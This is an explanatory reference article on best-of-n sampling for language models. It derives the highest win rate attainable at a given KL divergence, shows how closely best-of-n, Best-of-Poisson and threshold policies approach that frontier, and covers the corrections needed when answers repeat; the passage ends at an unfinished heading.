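# Best-of-n sampling and the highest win rate available at a given KL divergence

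## What are best-of-n sampling, win rate and KL divergence?

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same prompt n times, a second model scores the answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. It is one of several alignment methods, which aim to bring a model's output closer to what people want. Most of the others train the model further. Researchers compare these methods by win rate, which is how often the new answers beat the original model's answers, and KL divergence, which is how far the new behaviour has moved from the original. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved that best-of-n comes very close to the highest win rate any method can reach at the same KL divergence.

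### Best-of-n on a single prompt

The original model is called the reference model, or base model. It has usually been trained on some examples of good answers, but not on people's preferences between answers.

The scores come from a reward model, which assigns a number to each answer to a prompt. To build one, researchers show people pairs of answers and record which answer each person prefers. They then take a language model, replace its last layer with a single numerical output, and train it to give the preferred answers higher scores. *WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, used about 16,000 such comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred.

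Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and n is 4. The reference model might produce these answers, with invented scores:

| Draw | Answer, in short | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cover the stain with salt and wait | 0.3 |
| 2 | Blot it, then soak in cold water with wool detergent | 1.9 |
| 3 | Scrub it hard in hot water | −0.6 |
| 4 | Take it to a dry cleaner | 1.2 |

Best-of-4 returns the second answer and discards the other three. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by ten or replacing them with the ranks 1 to 4 would not change which answer it returns.

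A second run of best-of-4 would draw four new answers and might return a worse one. Best-of-n is therefore random, and it is a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible answer. Those probabilities differ from the reference model's. For example, best-of-4 returns an answer from the lower-scoring half of the reference model's output only when all four draws land in that half, which happens one time in sixteen.

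*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used best-of-n sampling with n between 8 and 512 to produce summaries of Reddit posts, and described it as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". The extra computation comes when the model is used, since it must generate n answers for every one a user sees.

### Win rate

The win rate of a policy is the probability that its answer beats a fresh answer from the reference model to the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win:

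$$W(\pi) = P\big(r(y) > r(y')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(y) = r(y')\big)$$

Here y is an answer from the policy π and y′ is an answer from the reference model. The reference model has a win rate of exactly 50% against itself, so a win rate above 50% is an improvement. Theoretical work usually compares the two answers using the same reward r that is used for selection in best-of-n. In experiments, a person or a separate model often picks the better answer, and some benchmarks replace the reference model with a stronger fixed model such as GPT-4.

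Win rate is more suitable than average score here because comparisons show which of two answers is better, but not by how much. Gui and colleagues note that such data identify the reward only up to a monotone transformation, meaning that scores changed in any way that keeps their order fit the observed preferences equally well. Such a change can alter which policy has the higher average, but it leaves win rates the same. Suppose a reference model's answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Policy A always gives an answer that scores 2, while policy B gives a 0 half the time and a 3 the other half. A has the higher average score, 2 to 1.5. If every score is cubed, the order of the answers stays the same, but B now has the higher average, 13.5 to 8. Counting a tie as half a win, the win rates against the reference model are 62.5% for A and 50% for B, both before and after cubing.

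Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, take the point further and doubt that a "true" numerical reward exists where people only make comparisons. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, formalize the argument. They require a measure of a model to rise with the probability that people prefer its answers, and to weight each comparison by how often the prompt and the two answers occur. They prove that the only measures that meet both requirements are the win rate and variants of it that apply an increasing function to each preference probability before averaging.

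Someone who trusts the Bradley-Terry formula can object here, because under that formula the gaps between scores are determined by how lopsided people's choices are. Zhang and Ranganath accept this, and show that under Bradley-Terry the average reward is itself one of their variants. They reply that real preferences need not follow the formula. Win rate also has a limitation, since a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

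### KL divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a policy has moved from the reference model. For each answer, take its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model (the density ratio). The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio, over answers that the policy itself produces:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

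KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Studies normally report its average over many prompts.

A toy model from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, makes the arithmetic easy. The model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-4 gives the bad answer only when all four draws are bad, so its probabilities are 15/16 for the good answer and 1/16 for the bad one. The density ratios are 1.875 and 0.125, and the KL divergence is

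$$\tfrac{15}{16}\log 1.875 + \tfrac{1}{16}\log 0.125 \approx 0.589 - 0.130 = 0.459 \text{ nats.}$$

Swapping the policy and the reference model would give 0.725, so the direction matters. In the direction used here, KL divergence is large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model hardly ever gives. Dropping answers that the reference model does give adds much less. If a policy keeps only answers that hold one tenth of the reference model's probability, and leaves their relative proportions unchanged, its KL divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

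A small KL divergence is desirable mainly because the reference model already does many things well, and the reward model measures few of them. Training a model to be more helpful should not make it worse at reasoning or double the length of its replies. Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL divergence as a sign that the reference model's capabilities are largely intact. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give a second reason in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which is that a reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and a policy far from the reference model produces text unlike that data.

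### The objective that the training methods share

Training methods build this concern into what they optimize. Instead of the highest average reward, they look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the KL-regularized objective, in which the number β sets the price of each nat. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what happens if β is zero. The best policy then puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer and repeats it forever. A better reward model would not cure this. Even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, they argue, nobody would want a language model that could produce only one text.

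With a positive β the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is an exponential tilt of the reference model. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the derivation, which comes down to rewriting the objective as

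$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is at most zero and equals zero only when π is π*, so π* scores higher than every other policy.

In the two-answer model, give the good answer a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0. The tilt then produces the good answer 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with β = 0.25. Real models are also sensitive to β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists three policies that started from the same model and were trained against the same reward model. Their KL divergences were 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats for β = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, respectively.

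Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, approaches the tilt by trial and error. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a general reinforcement-learning algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of training a language model, the current policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. The update then makes the tokens (the word fragments from which the model builds text) of better-than-expected answers more likely, and those of worse-than-expected answers less likely. PPO keeps each update small by comparing a token's new probability with its probability before the update. Once the ratio leaves a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, pushing it further no longer improves the objective. This limits only the change in each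 round, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model. A separate KL penalty discourages that drift, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, applies it at every token.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets at the same tilt through algebra. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and solved it for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Computing Z means summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference Z cancels. What remains is a formula for human choices that contains the policy and the reference model and nothing else unknown. For a pair in which people preferred answer w to answer l, DPO minimizes

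$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(l)}\right).$$

DPO training raises the density ratio of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and it adjusts most on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. It needs only a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no answers generated by the policy during training.

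If people's choices follow Bradley-Terry, the exact solution for both methods is the exponential tilt, but a finite training run may not reach it. Zhang and Ranganath compared several objectives built around win rate and found that, in their experiments, performance depended much more on the success of the optimization than on the choice of objective.

### Reading a plot of win rate against KL

A single win rate is weak evidence of which method is better, because each method can achieve more reward with more KL divergence. Researchers therefore usually compare methods on a plot with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and win rate on the vertical axis. The reference model is at zero nats and 50%, and best-of-4 in the two-answer model is at 0.46 nats and 72%. Each method traces a curve as one of its settings varies. That setting is n for best-of-n, β for DPO, and β or the number of training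 steps for PPO. At any given KL divergence, the higher curve is better. Some studies plot average reward instead of win rate. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, compares a new training method with PPO in this way by varying the penalty coefficient.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) suggest thinking of KL divergence as "a resource to be spent". On that view, a researcher sets a KL budget, the largest divergence from the reference model that a policy may have, and asks how high a win rate a policy can reach within it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still measures optimization effort by such a budget, for both best-of-n and tilted policies.

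The frontier is the curve of the highest win rate attainable at each limit on KL divergence from the reference model. A policy can easily fall below it. For example, a policy might open every reply with "Certainly!", which the reference model does one time in a hundred, and then continue as the reference model would after that opening. Its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, slightly more than the 4.5 nats that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* lists for best-of-256. But if judges are indifferent to the word and to what tends to follow it, the policy's win rate is still 50%.

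Best-of-n has outperformed reinforcement learning in several comparisons, although it computes no gradients and has no β or other explicit control on KL divergence. One would expect the curves of PPO and DPO to lie closest to the frontier, because both methods are derived from an objective that weighs reward against KL divergence. In *WebGPT*, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to the starting model's 68% of the time, against 58% for a version trained with PPO. Gao and colleagues, who did plot reward against KL, found reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient". Reviewing several such comparisons, Beirami and colleagues wrote that the curves of best-of-n "even dominate" those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning and of more elaborate methods, and they gave this record as their reason for working out the theory.

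## What is the highest win rate a KL budget allows, and how close does best-of-n come?

Best-of-2 uses 0.193 nats of KL divergence and beats the reference model 66.7% of the time. The highest win rate any policy can achieve with at most that much KL divergence is 67.6%, and the gap is smaller for larger n. Gui and colleagues proved this by reducing every policy to a curve on the interval from 0 to 1, which turns win rate and KL divergence into short integrals.

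The proof assumes a continuum of possible answers to each prompt, all with different scores, so samples never repeat or tie. Real models do give the same answer more than once, very often on some prompts, and the formulas then need correcting.

### Win rate is average rank

The reward rank of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. Suppose the advice to soak the wool jumper in cold water outscores 90% of what the reference model would write about the stain. Its rank is 0.9, and a fresh answer from the reference model loses to it 90% of the time. A policy that always gave this answer would have a win rate of 90%. If it gave this answer half the time and one of rank 0.5 the other half, its win rate would be 70%. In general,

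$$W(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[u(y)],$$

where u(y) is the rank of answer y. Beirami and colleagues prove the same equality for models with ties, using a rank that counts tied answers as half.

The reference model's own ranks are uniform on [0, 1]. By definition, one tenth of its answers have a rank of 0.1 or less, and the same goes for every other fraction. This holds for any prompt and any reward model, whether the scores are bunched tightly or spread widely. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) assume uniform scores from the start and argue that this loses little generality, since replacing scores with ranks makes them uniform.

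Now let g(u) be the density of a policy's ranks. The reference model has density 1 everywhere, so g(u) is also the policy's density ratio at rank u. Win rate and KL divergence are then

$$W = \int_0^1 u\,g(u)\,du, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 g(u)\log g(u)\,du.$$

The problem no longer depends on the prompt, the text of the answers or the size of the scores. The policy that opens every reply with "Certainly!" doesn't raise its win rate, because the replies it favours have ranks scattered from 0 to 1. To get a high win rate for its KL, a policy has to put its density where the ranks are high. The remaining step is to find the best shape for g.

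### The best shape is an exponential

Consider moving a sliver of probability from rank 0.5 to rank 0.8. Per unit of probability moved, the win rate rises by 0.3 and the KL divergence rises by log g(0.8) − log g(0.5). At the best policy, the exchange rate between the two must be the same for every pair of ranks. Otherwise one could make the cheap moves, undo some expensive ones, and end up with a higher win rate at the same KL divergence. A constant exchange rate means that log g(u) goes up by the same amount for each step in u, so it is a straight line. Call its slope c. Then

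$$g_c(u) = \frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c - 1},$$

where the factor in front makes the total probability one. This is the exponential tilt from the KL-regularized objective, with the rank in place of the reward and c in place of 1/β. At the budget of best-of-2, c is about 2.29. The optimal policy then makes the reference model's very best answers 2.55 times as likely as before, and its very worst ones 0.26 times as likely.

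The argument about slivers finds the only candidate of this kind, but does not quite prove that nothing beats it. The identity that Lambert uses to solve the KL-regularized objective does. Write π_c for the policy with density g_c. With the rank as the reward, the identity becomes, for any policy π at all,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = c\,W(\pi) - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c).$$

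To check it, split log g into log(g/g_c) + log g_c, substitute the formula for g_c, and average over π. The last term is zero for π_c and positive for every other policy, so

$$W(\pi) \le \frac{1}{c}\left(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}\right).$$

For π_c the two sides are equal. Any other policy with the same KL divergence or less therefore has a lower win rate.

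*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the optimal policy for arbitrary rewards is again a tilt, starting from a KL budget instead of a penalty. Average reward is linear in the policy and the policies within the budget form a convex set, so maximizing average reward is a convex optimization problem. The tilt's constant is chosen so that the policy uses the entire budget.

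The proof by Gui and colleagues takes the maximum over every policy, as does the argument above, although the abstract of their preprint claims optimality only among policies that reweight the reference model by a function of the reward. PPO, DPO, a much larger model, and a person writing the answers by hand therefore cannot exceed the frontier, as long as the answers are scored with the same reward and the KL divergence is measured from the same reference model. A policy that gives answers the reference model could never produce has infinite KL divergence, so it exceeds any finite budget.

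### The frontier in numbers

Integrating g_c gives the win rate and KL divergence of the optimal policy:

$$W(c) = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac{1}{c}, \qquad D(c) = c\,W(c) - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

As c grows from zero, the win rate and KL divergence trace the whole frontier, starting at 50% and zero nats. A win rate of 60% requires 0.06 nats, 75% requires 0.41, 90% requires 1.30 and 99% requires 3.61.

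The slope of the frontier at each point is 1/c, so the frontier starts very steep and flattens steadily. For small budgets, the win rate is close to 1/2 + √(KL/6), and even a hundredth of a nat adds about four percentage points. For budgets above two nats or so, the chance of losing is close to e^(−1−KL), so each further nat divides it by about e, or 2.7.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) derived the same tilt as a special case in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They looked for the policy that performs best when one draws k answers from it and counts only the best of them, and they found an explicit formula for the case where the reward is the rank. For k = 1, the formula reduces to the exponential tilt in u.

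### Every prompt gets the same tilt

Studies average KL divergence over many prompts. For a given average, the average win rate is highest when every prompt has the same KL divergence, and hence the same c. Ranks are uniform on every prompt, so every prompt has the same frontier. The frontier's slope falls as KL divergence rises, so moving a small amount of KL from a prompt with more to one with less raises the average win rate. In the proof by Gui and colleagues, this appears as a normalizing constant, β(e^(1/β) − 1), that does not depend on the prompt.

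A tilt in the raw reward behaves differently. Suppose that the reference model's scores run evenly from 0 to 4 on one prompt and from 0 to 1 on another, and take β = 1. The tilt e^r is then e^(4u) on the first prompt and e^u on the second:

| | KL (nats) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 4 | 0.479 | 76.9% |
| Scores from 0 to 1 | 0.041 | 58.2% |
| Average of the two prompts | 0.260 | 67.5% |
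| Same rank tilt on both prompts | 0.260 | 70.3% |

The raw tilt's win rate is almost three percentage points below the maximum, a gap three times the largest shortfall of best-of-n. Better training would not close this gap, because the raw tilt is the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective. That objective measures gains in reward, and more reward can be gained on the first prompt. Someone who believes that a unit of reward means the same thing on both prompts should prefer the raw tilt, but comparisons alone give no reason to believe this.

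In the published version of their abstract, Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as essentially the policy that reinforcement learning would reach after a monotone transformation of the reward. This transformation replaces each score with its rank.

### Best-of-n in the same terms

Best-of-n draws n ranks from the uniform distribution and keeps the highest. The highest is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density

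$$g_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

Best-of-2 multiplies a response's probability under the base model by a factor that rises linearly with the response's reward rank, from 0 at the bottom to 2 at the top. For best-of-8, the factor stays close to zero over the lower half of the ranks and climbs to 8 at the top.

To find best-of-n's win rate, Beirami and colleagues suggest imagining n + 1 draws from the reference model, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n wins unless the opponent has the best one, so its win rate is n/(n + 1).

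The KL divergence is the average of log(n u^(n−1)), which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u. If u is uniform, −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The highest of n ranks has the smallest −log u, and the smallest of n such exponential variables has mean 1/n. So the average of log u is −1/n, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula is older than the optimality result. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) starts from the rough estimate that best-of-n samples from the top 1/n of the reference model's answers, which would give a KL divergence of log n nats. This estimate is too high by (n − 1)/n, or nearly one nat when n is large, because best-of-n also returns some answers from below the top 1/n.

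Since log n grows slowly, best-of-n cannot go very far from the reference model. According to the same post, reaching 10 nats takes an n of around 60,000, and 10 nats is roughly how far reinforcement learning had gone in OpenAI's summarization work before the true objective began to fall.

Neither formula depends on the prompt, so best-of-n with a fixed n has the same KL divergence on every prompt. Reaching the frontier requires this even split of the KL budget. Best-of-n achieves it without estimating any KL divergence or putting scores from different prompts on a common scale.

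### How large the gap is

The two policies can be compared at the same KL divergence by setting D(c) equal to that of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, solving for c, and computing W(c). The results below are this reference's own calculations. The last column is for a threshold policy with the same KL divergence, which keeps sampling until an answer's score passes a fixed threshold.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Highest possible | Gap (points) | Threshold policy |
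|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.92 | 58.8% |
| 3 | 0.432 | 75.0% | 75.6% | 0.64 | 67.5% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.0% | 80.4% | 0.40 | 73.5% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 0.08 | 85.0% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0.01 | 92.0% |

Among whole numbers n, the gap is widest at n = 2, as Gui and colleagues also report. The density n u^(n−1) is defined for fractional n too. With those values included, the gap peaks at about 0.95 percentage points near n = 1.8, so it stays below one percentage point along the whole curve.

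For large n, the gap is roughly 1/(2n³). The optimal policy with the same KL divergence has c close to n e^(1/n) and loses with probability close to 1/c, which expands to 1/n − 1/n² + 1/(2n³). Best-of-n loses with probability 1/(n + 1), which expands to 1/n − 1/n² + 1/n³. The two expansions first differ in the third term. At n = 64, the gap is about two in a million.

Even the largest gap would be hard to detect in an experiment. Separating 66.7% from 67.6% by two standard errors takes about 20,000 independent comparisons for each policy. If a study finds a method several points above best-of-n at equal KL divergence, the cause must be a mismatch between the judge and the reward used for selection, a poor estimate of the KL divergence, or answers that break the continuum assumption.

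The difference looks larger when one fixes the win rate and compares the KL divergence. Best-of-2 reaches a win rate of two thirds with a KL divergence of 0.193 nats, 12% more than the 0.173 nats needed. Best-of-3 uses 0.432 nats where 0.409 would be enough, an excess of about 6%. The excess falls to 3% at n = 4 and to less than 1% at n = 8. The gap in KL divergence is roughly the gap in win rate multiplied by c, the inverse of the frontier's slope, so on the flat part of the curve a tiny shortfall in win rate can still correspond to a visible difference in KL divergence. Someone mainly concerned with limiting KL divergence might therefore call best-of-2 nearly optimal rather than optimal.

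These win rates all assume that the reward used for selection also decides which response wins. The formula gives best-of-64 a win rate of 98.5%, but its win rate with human judges in *WebGPT* was 68%.

### Why the two curves nearly coincide

The identity that proved the optimality of the tilt also gives the exact size of the gap. If π and π_c have the same KL divergence from the reference model, then

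$$W(\pi_c) - W(\pi) = \frac{1}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_c).$$

The shortfall in win rate is the policy's KL divergence from the optimum, divided by c. For best-of-2 this is 0.021 nats divided by 2.29, or about 0.009. KL divergence between two similar distributions depends on the square of the difference between them, so a density that is off by a tenth in places lowers the win rate by only a small fraction of a point. Best-of-n can therefore come close to the highest win rate even though its density only roughly matches the exponential.

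That it is roughly the right shape follows from writing the power as an exponential:

$$n\,u^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}.$$

So best-of-n is an exponential tilt with log u as the score instead of u. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the densities of best-of-n and the exponential tilt, using the KL divergence between them to find when they are equal. Equating the two formulas shows that the reward must be a multiple of log u plus a constant. For every n, best-of-n is therefore exactly optimal for a slightly different goal, the highest average log rank at a given KL divergence.

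Near the top of the range the two goals are almost the same, because log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to 1. At a rank of 0.9, log u is −0.105 and u − 1 is −0.1. At 0.5 they are −0.69 and −0.5, and at the bottom log u falls to minus infinity while u − 1 stops at −1. The difference matters only for low-ranked answers, which best-of-n seldom returns. With n = 8, 94% of its answers rank above 0.7, but with n = 2 only 51% do, which is why the gap is widest at n = 2.

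Best-of-n avoids the worst answers more than it should, as the case n = 2 shows. The density of best-of-2 is lower than the optimal density in roughly the bottom fifth and the top fifth of the ranks, and higher in between. Best-of-2 returns an answer from the bottom 2% only once in 2,500 runs. Avoiding these answers so strongly adds little to the win rate, because an answer of rank 0.01 and one of rank 0.1 both lose nearly every comparison. The optimal policy returns more of the worst answers and uses the KL divergence this saves to return the best answers more often.

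### Reaching the frontier with a random number of draws

Khalaf and colleagues get closer to the frontier by letting the number of draws vary. In their method, Best-of-Poisson, the model answers each prompt once and then a random number of further times, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and the user again sees only the highest-scoring answer. The density of that answer's rank u is (1 + μu)e^(μ(u−1)), which has an exponential factor, as the optimal tilt does. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that the method's KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above that of the optimal tilt with the same average score, which for uniform scores is the win rate. With μ = 1.36, or 2.36 draws on average, the method wins two thirds of its comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.173 nats, the same as the optimum to three decimal places.

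A small change makes the match exact. Take the number of draws N from a Poisson distribution with mean c, try again whenever it comes out as zero, and then run best-of-N. The probability that N = n is cⁿ/(n!(e^c − 1)), so the density of the final answer's rank is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{c^n}{n!\,(e^c-1)}\; n\,u^{n-1} \;=\; \frac{c}{e^c-1}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(cu)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!} \;=\; \frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1},$$

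and this is the optimal tilt itself. The series for e^(cu) is a weighted sum of powers of u, and each power is the density of best-of-n for some n.

In the continuous case, any program that can sample from the reference model and rank the answers can reach every point of the frontier. Exponential tilts are usually hard to sample from. Khalaf and colleagues point out that generating even one token from a tilted language model would require summing over every possible continuation. Tilting by rank avoids this sum because the normalizing constant (e^c − 1)/c is known in advance.

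It also shows that best-of-n falls short of the highest possible win rate only because it fixes the number of draws. Randomizing that number helps little in practice. At the KL divergence of best-of-2, the exact method makes 2.55 draws on average and raises the win rate by 0.9 percentage points over best-of-2. But it can match any KL budget, whereas best-of-n is limited to certain values, starting with 0, 0.193 and 0.432 nats.

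### Why a threshold does worse

Sampling repeatedly and keeping a good answer does not guarantee a near-optimal win rate. The threshold policy does this, as best-of-n does, but its win rate is well below the highest possible at the same KL divergence.

Let w be the chance that a single sample passes the threshold. The policy gives only answers above the threshold, in their original proportions, so its density is zero for ranks up to 1 − w and 1/w beyond. Every answer it gives has the same density ratio, 1/w, so the KL divergence is log(1/w). Its ranks are uniform between 1 − w and 1, so the average rank, which equals the win rate, is 1 − w/2. *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same KL divergence for taking the first sample that lands in a chosen subset. Beirami and colleagues, who call the method rewind-and-repeat, derived both formulas.

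At 0.193 nats, w is 0.82, so the threshold policy discards the worst 18% of answers and raises the probability of all the others by the same factor. The exponential instead raises the density steadily from the worst answer to the best. As a result, the threshold policy wins 58.8% of the time where 67.6% is possible, and its KL divergence from the optimum is 0.20 nats, almost ten times that of best-of-2.

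The comparison is worse for the threshold policy at small budgets. Its gain over 50% is about half its KL divergence, so at 0.01 nats it wins 50.5% of the time, against 54.1% on the frontier. At large budgets its chance of losing is e^(−KL)/2, 36% more than the optimum's e^(−1−KL). To match best-of-n's win rate, the threshold policy needs w = 2/(n + 1), and so a KL divergence of log((n + 1)/2). For n = 2 that is 0.405 nats, more than twice what best-of-2 uses. As n grows, the extra KL divergence approaches 1 − log 2, or 0.31 nats.

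Beirami and colleagues found the same order when they plotted all three curves for a model that gives each answer a low probability. The best-of-n curve nearly matched the optimal curve, and the threshold policy's curve was below both.

These figures are a best case for the threshold policy, because they assume that the same share of samples passes on every prompt. A single cut-off score for all prompts would let most samples through on easy prompts and very few on hard ones, so the KL divergence would vary from prompt to prompt. Because win rate rises more and more slowly with KL divergence, the average win rate would then be lower than the formula gives at the same average KL divergence. The threshold policy does use fewer samples than best-of-n. It needs 1/w draws on average, so it reaches the same win rate with (n + 1)/2 draws instead of n.

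## What changes when the model has only a few likely answers?

A language model asked for the capital of France gives much the same reply every time, so best-of-8 has little to choose from. The formulas for best-of-n, a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n and a win rate of n/(n + 1), assume that answers never repeat or tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that both formulas are only upper bounds for models with a finite set of answers. They are accurate when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws, but can be far too high when repeats are likely.

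A model with one good and one bad answer, each with probability 1/2, is an extreme case. Best-of-n returns the bad answer with probability 2^(−n).

| n | KL, formula | KL, actual | Win rate, formula | Win rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 80.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.668 | 88.9% | 74.8% |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 94.1% | 75.0% |

The reference model gives the good answer half the time, so no policy can more than double that answer's probability, and the actual KL divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. The win rate can't exceed 75%, because even a policy that always gives the good answer ties with the reference model half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

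### Why both formulas are too high

Arrange the answers from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as wide as its probability. Drawing an answer then amounts to picking a random point and seeing whose stretch it lands in. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the answer at the highest one. If F_i is the combined probability of answer i and everything worse, best-of-n returns answer i with probability

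$$F_i^{\,n} - F_{i-1}^{\,n}.$$

In the continuous case, the density n u^(n−1) rises from left to right across each stretch, which adds to the KL divergence. But if the whole stretch is one answer, best-of-n can't favor its right end over its left, so only the average density over the stretch matters. Replacing a varying density with its average always lowers the KL divergence, because x log x is convex.

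The win rate falls for a similar reason if ties count as half a win. An answer's rank is then the midpoint of its stretch. The highest of n random points tends to land to the right of that midpoint, so the continuous formula scores best-of-n as if it returned a slightly better answer than it does. Gui and colleagues instead count a tie as either a full win or no win, and prove that the continuous win rate lies between the two results, which are 87.5% and 37.5% for best-of-2 in the two-answer model.

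Different answers with the same score behave like a single answer, as long as best-of-n breaks ties at random. For example, if a program marks solutions to a maths problem as right or wrong, there are only two scores, so the formulas fail just as they do for the two-answer model, even if the model never writes the same solution twice. In the bounds that follow, an "answer" therefore means a group of answers with equal scores.

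### How large the errors can be

Let p_i be the probability of answer i, and let δ be the largest of these probabilities. Beirami and colleagues prove that

$$0 \le \log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n} - D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le 2n(n-1)\sum_i p_i^2 \le 2n(n-1)\,\delta,$$

$$0 \le \tfrac{n}{n+1} - W \le \tfrac{n-1}{2}\sum_i p_i^2 \le \tfrac{n-1}{2}\,\delta.$$

The sum of the squared answer probabilities is the probability that two draws give the same answer. A more general theorem by Gui and colleagues, applied to best-of-n, gives a KL bound of n(n − 1) times this sum, half as large as the earlier bound.

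For best-of-8, the first bound guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 11,000. Long answers easily meet this condition. Even a reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

The true errors are usually much smaller than the bounds. With 100 equally likely answers and n = 4, the bounds allow errors of 0.24 nats in the KL divergence and 1.5 percentage points in the win rate, while the actual errors are below 0.0001 nats and about 0.003 points. For best-of-2, the error in the win rate is exactly one sixth of the sum of the cubes of the probabilities p_i. This error is 4.2 points in the two-answer model and almost zero when every p_i is small.

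The KL error becomes large once n is well above 1/ε, where ε is the probability of the best answer. Best-of-n then almost always returns that answer, and its KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε) while the formula's value keeps growing. The KL divergence can also level off temporarily at a smaller n. Beirami and colleagues plot a model with five answers, in which the best has probability 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The KL divergence first levels off near log 4, or 1.4 nats, because best-of-n almost always returns the second-best answer. It rises again only when n reaches about 10,000 and best-of-n starts to return the best answer.

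The researchers also tested a real model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on four prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models. The formula gave values that were clearly too high for two of the four prompts, including the one about the capital of France, even at n of about 20. The researchers chose the prompts by hand and used the model's own probability for each answer as the reward. With this reward, the best answer is also the most common one, which is the case where the formula is least accurate. The results were similar when the reward favoured short answers instead.

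Gui and colleagues reply to this work in a footnote, arguing that a language model has so many possible responses, each so improbable, that the KL divergence almost equals the formula. This argument is convincing for dialogue and summaries, which they used in their experiments, but not for short factual questions or for rewards with only a few possible values.

### What this does to published plots

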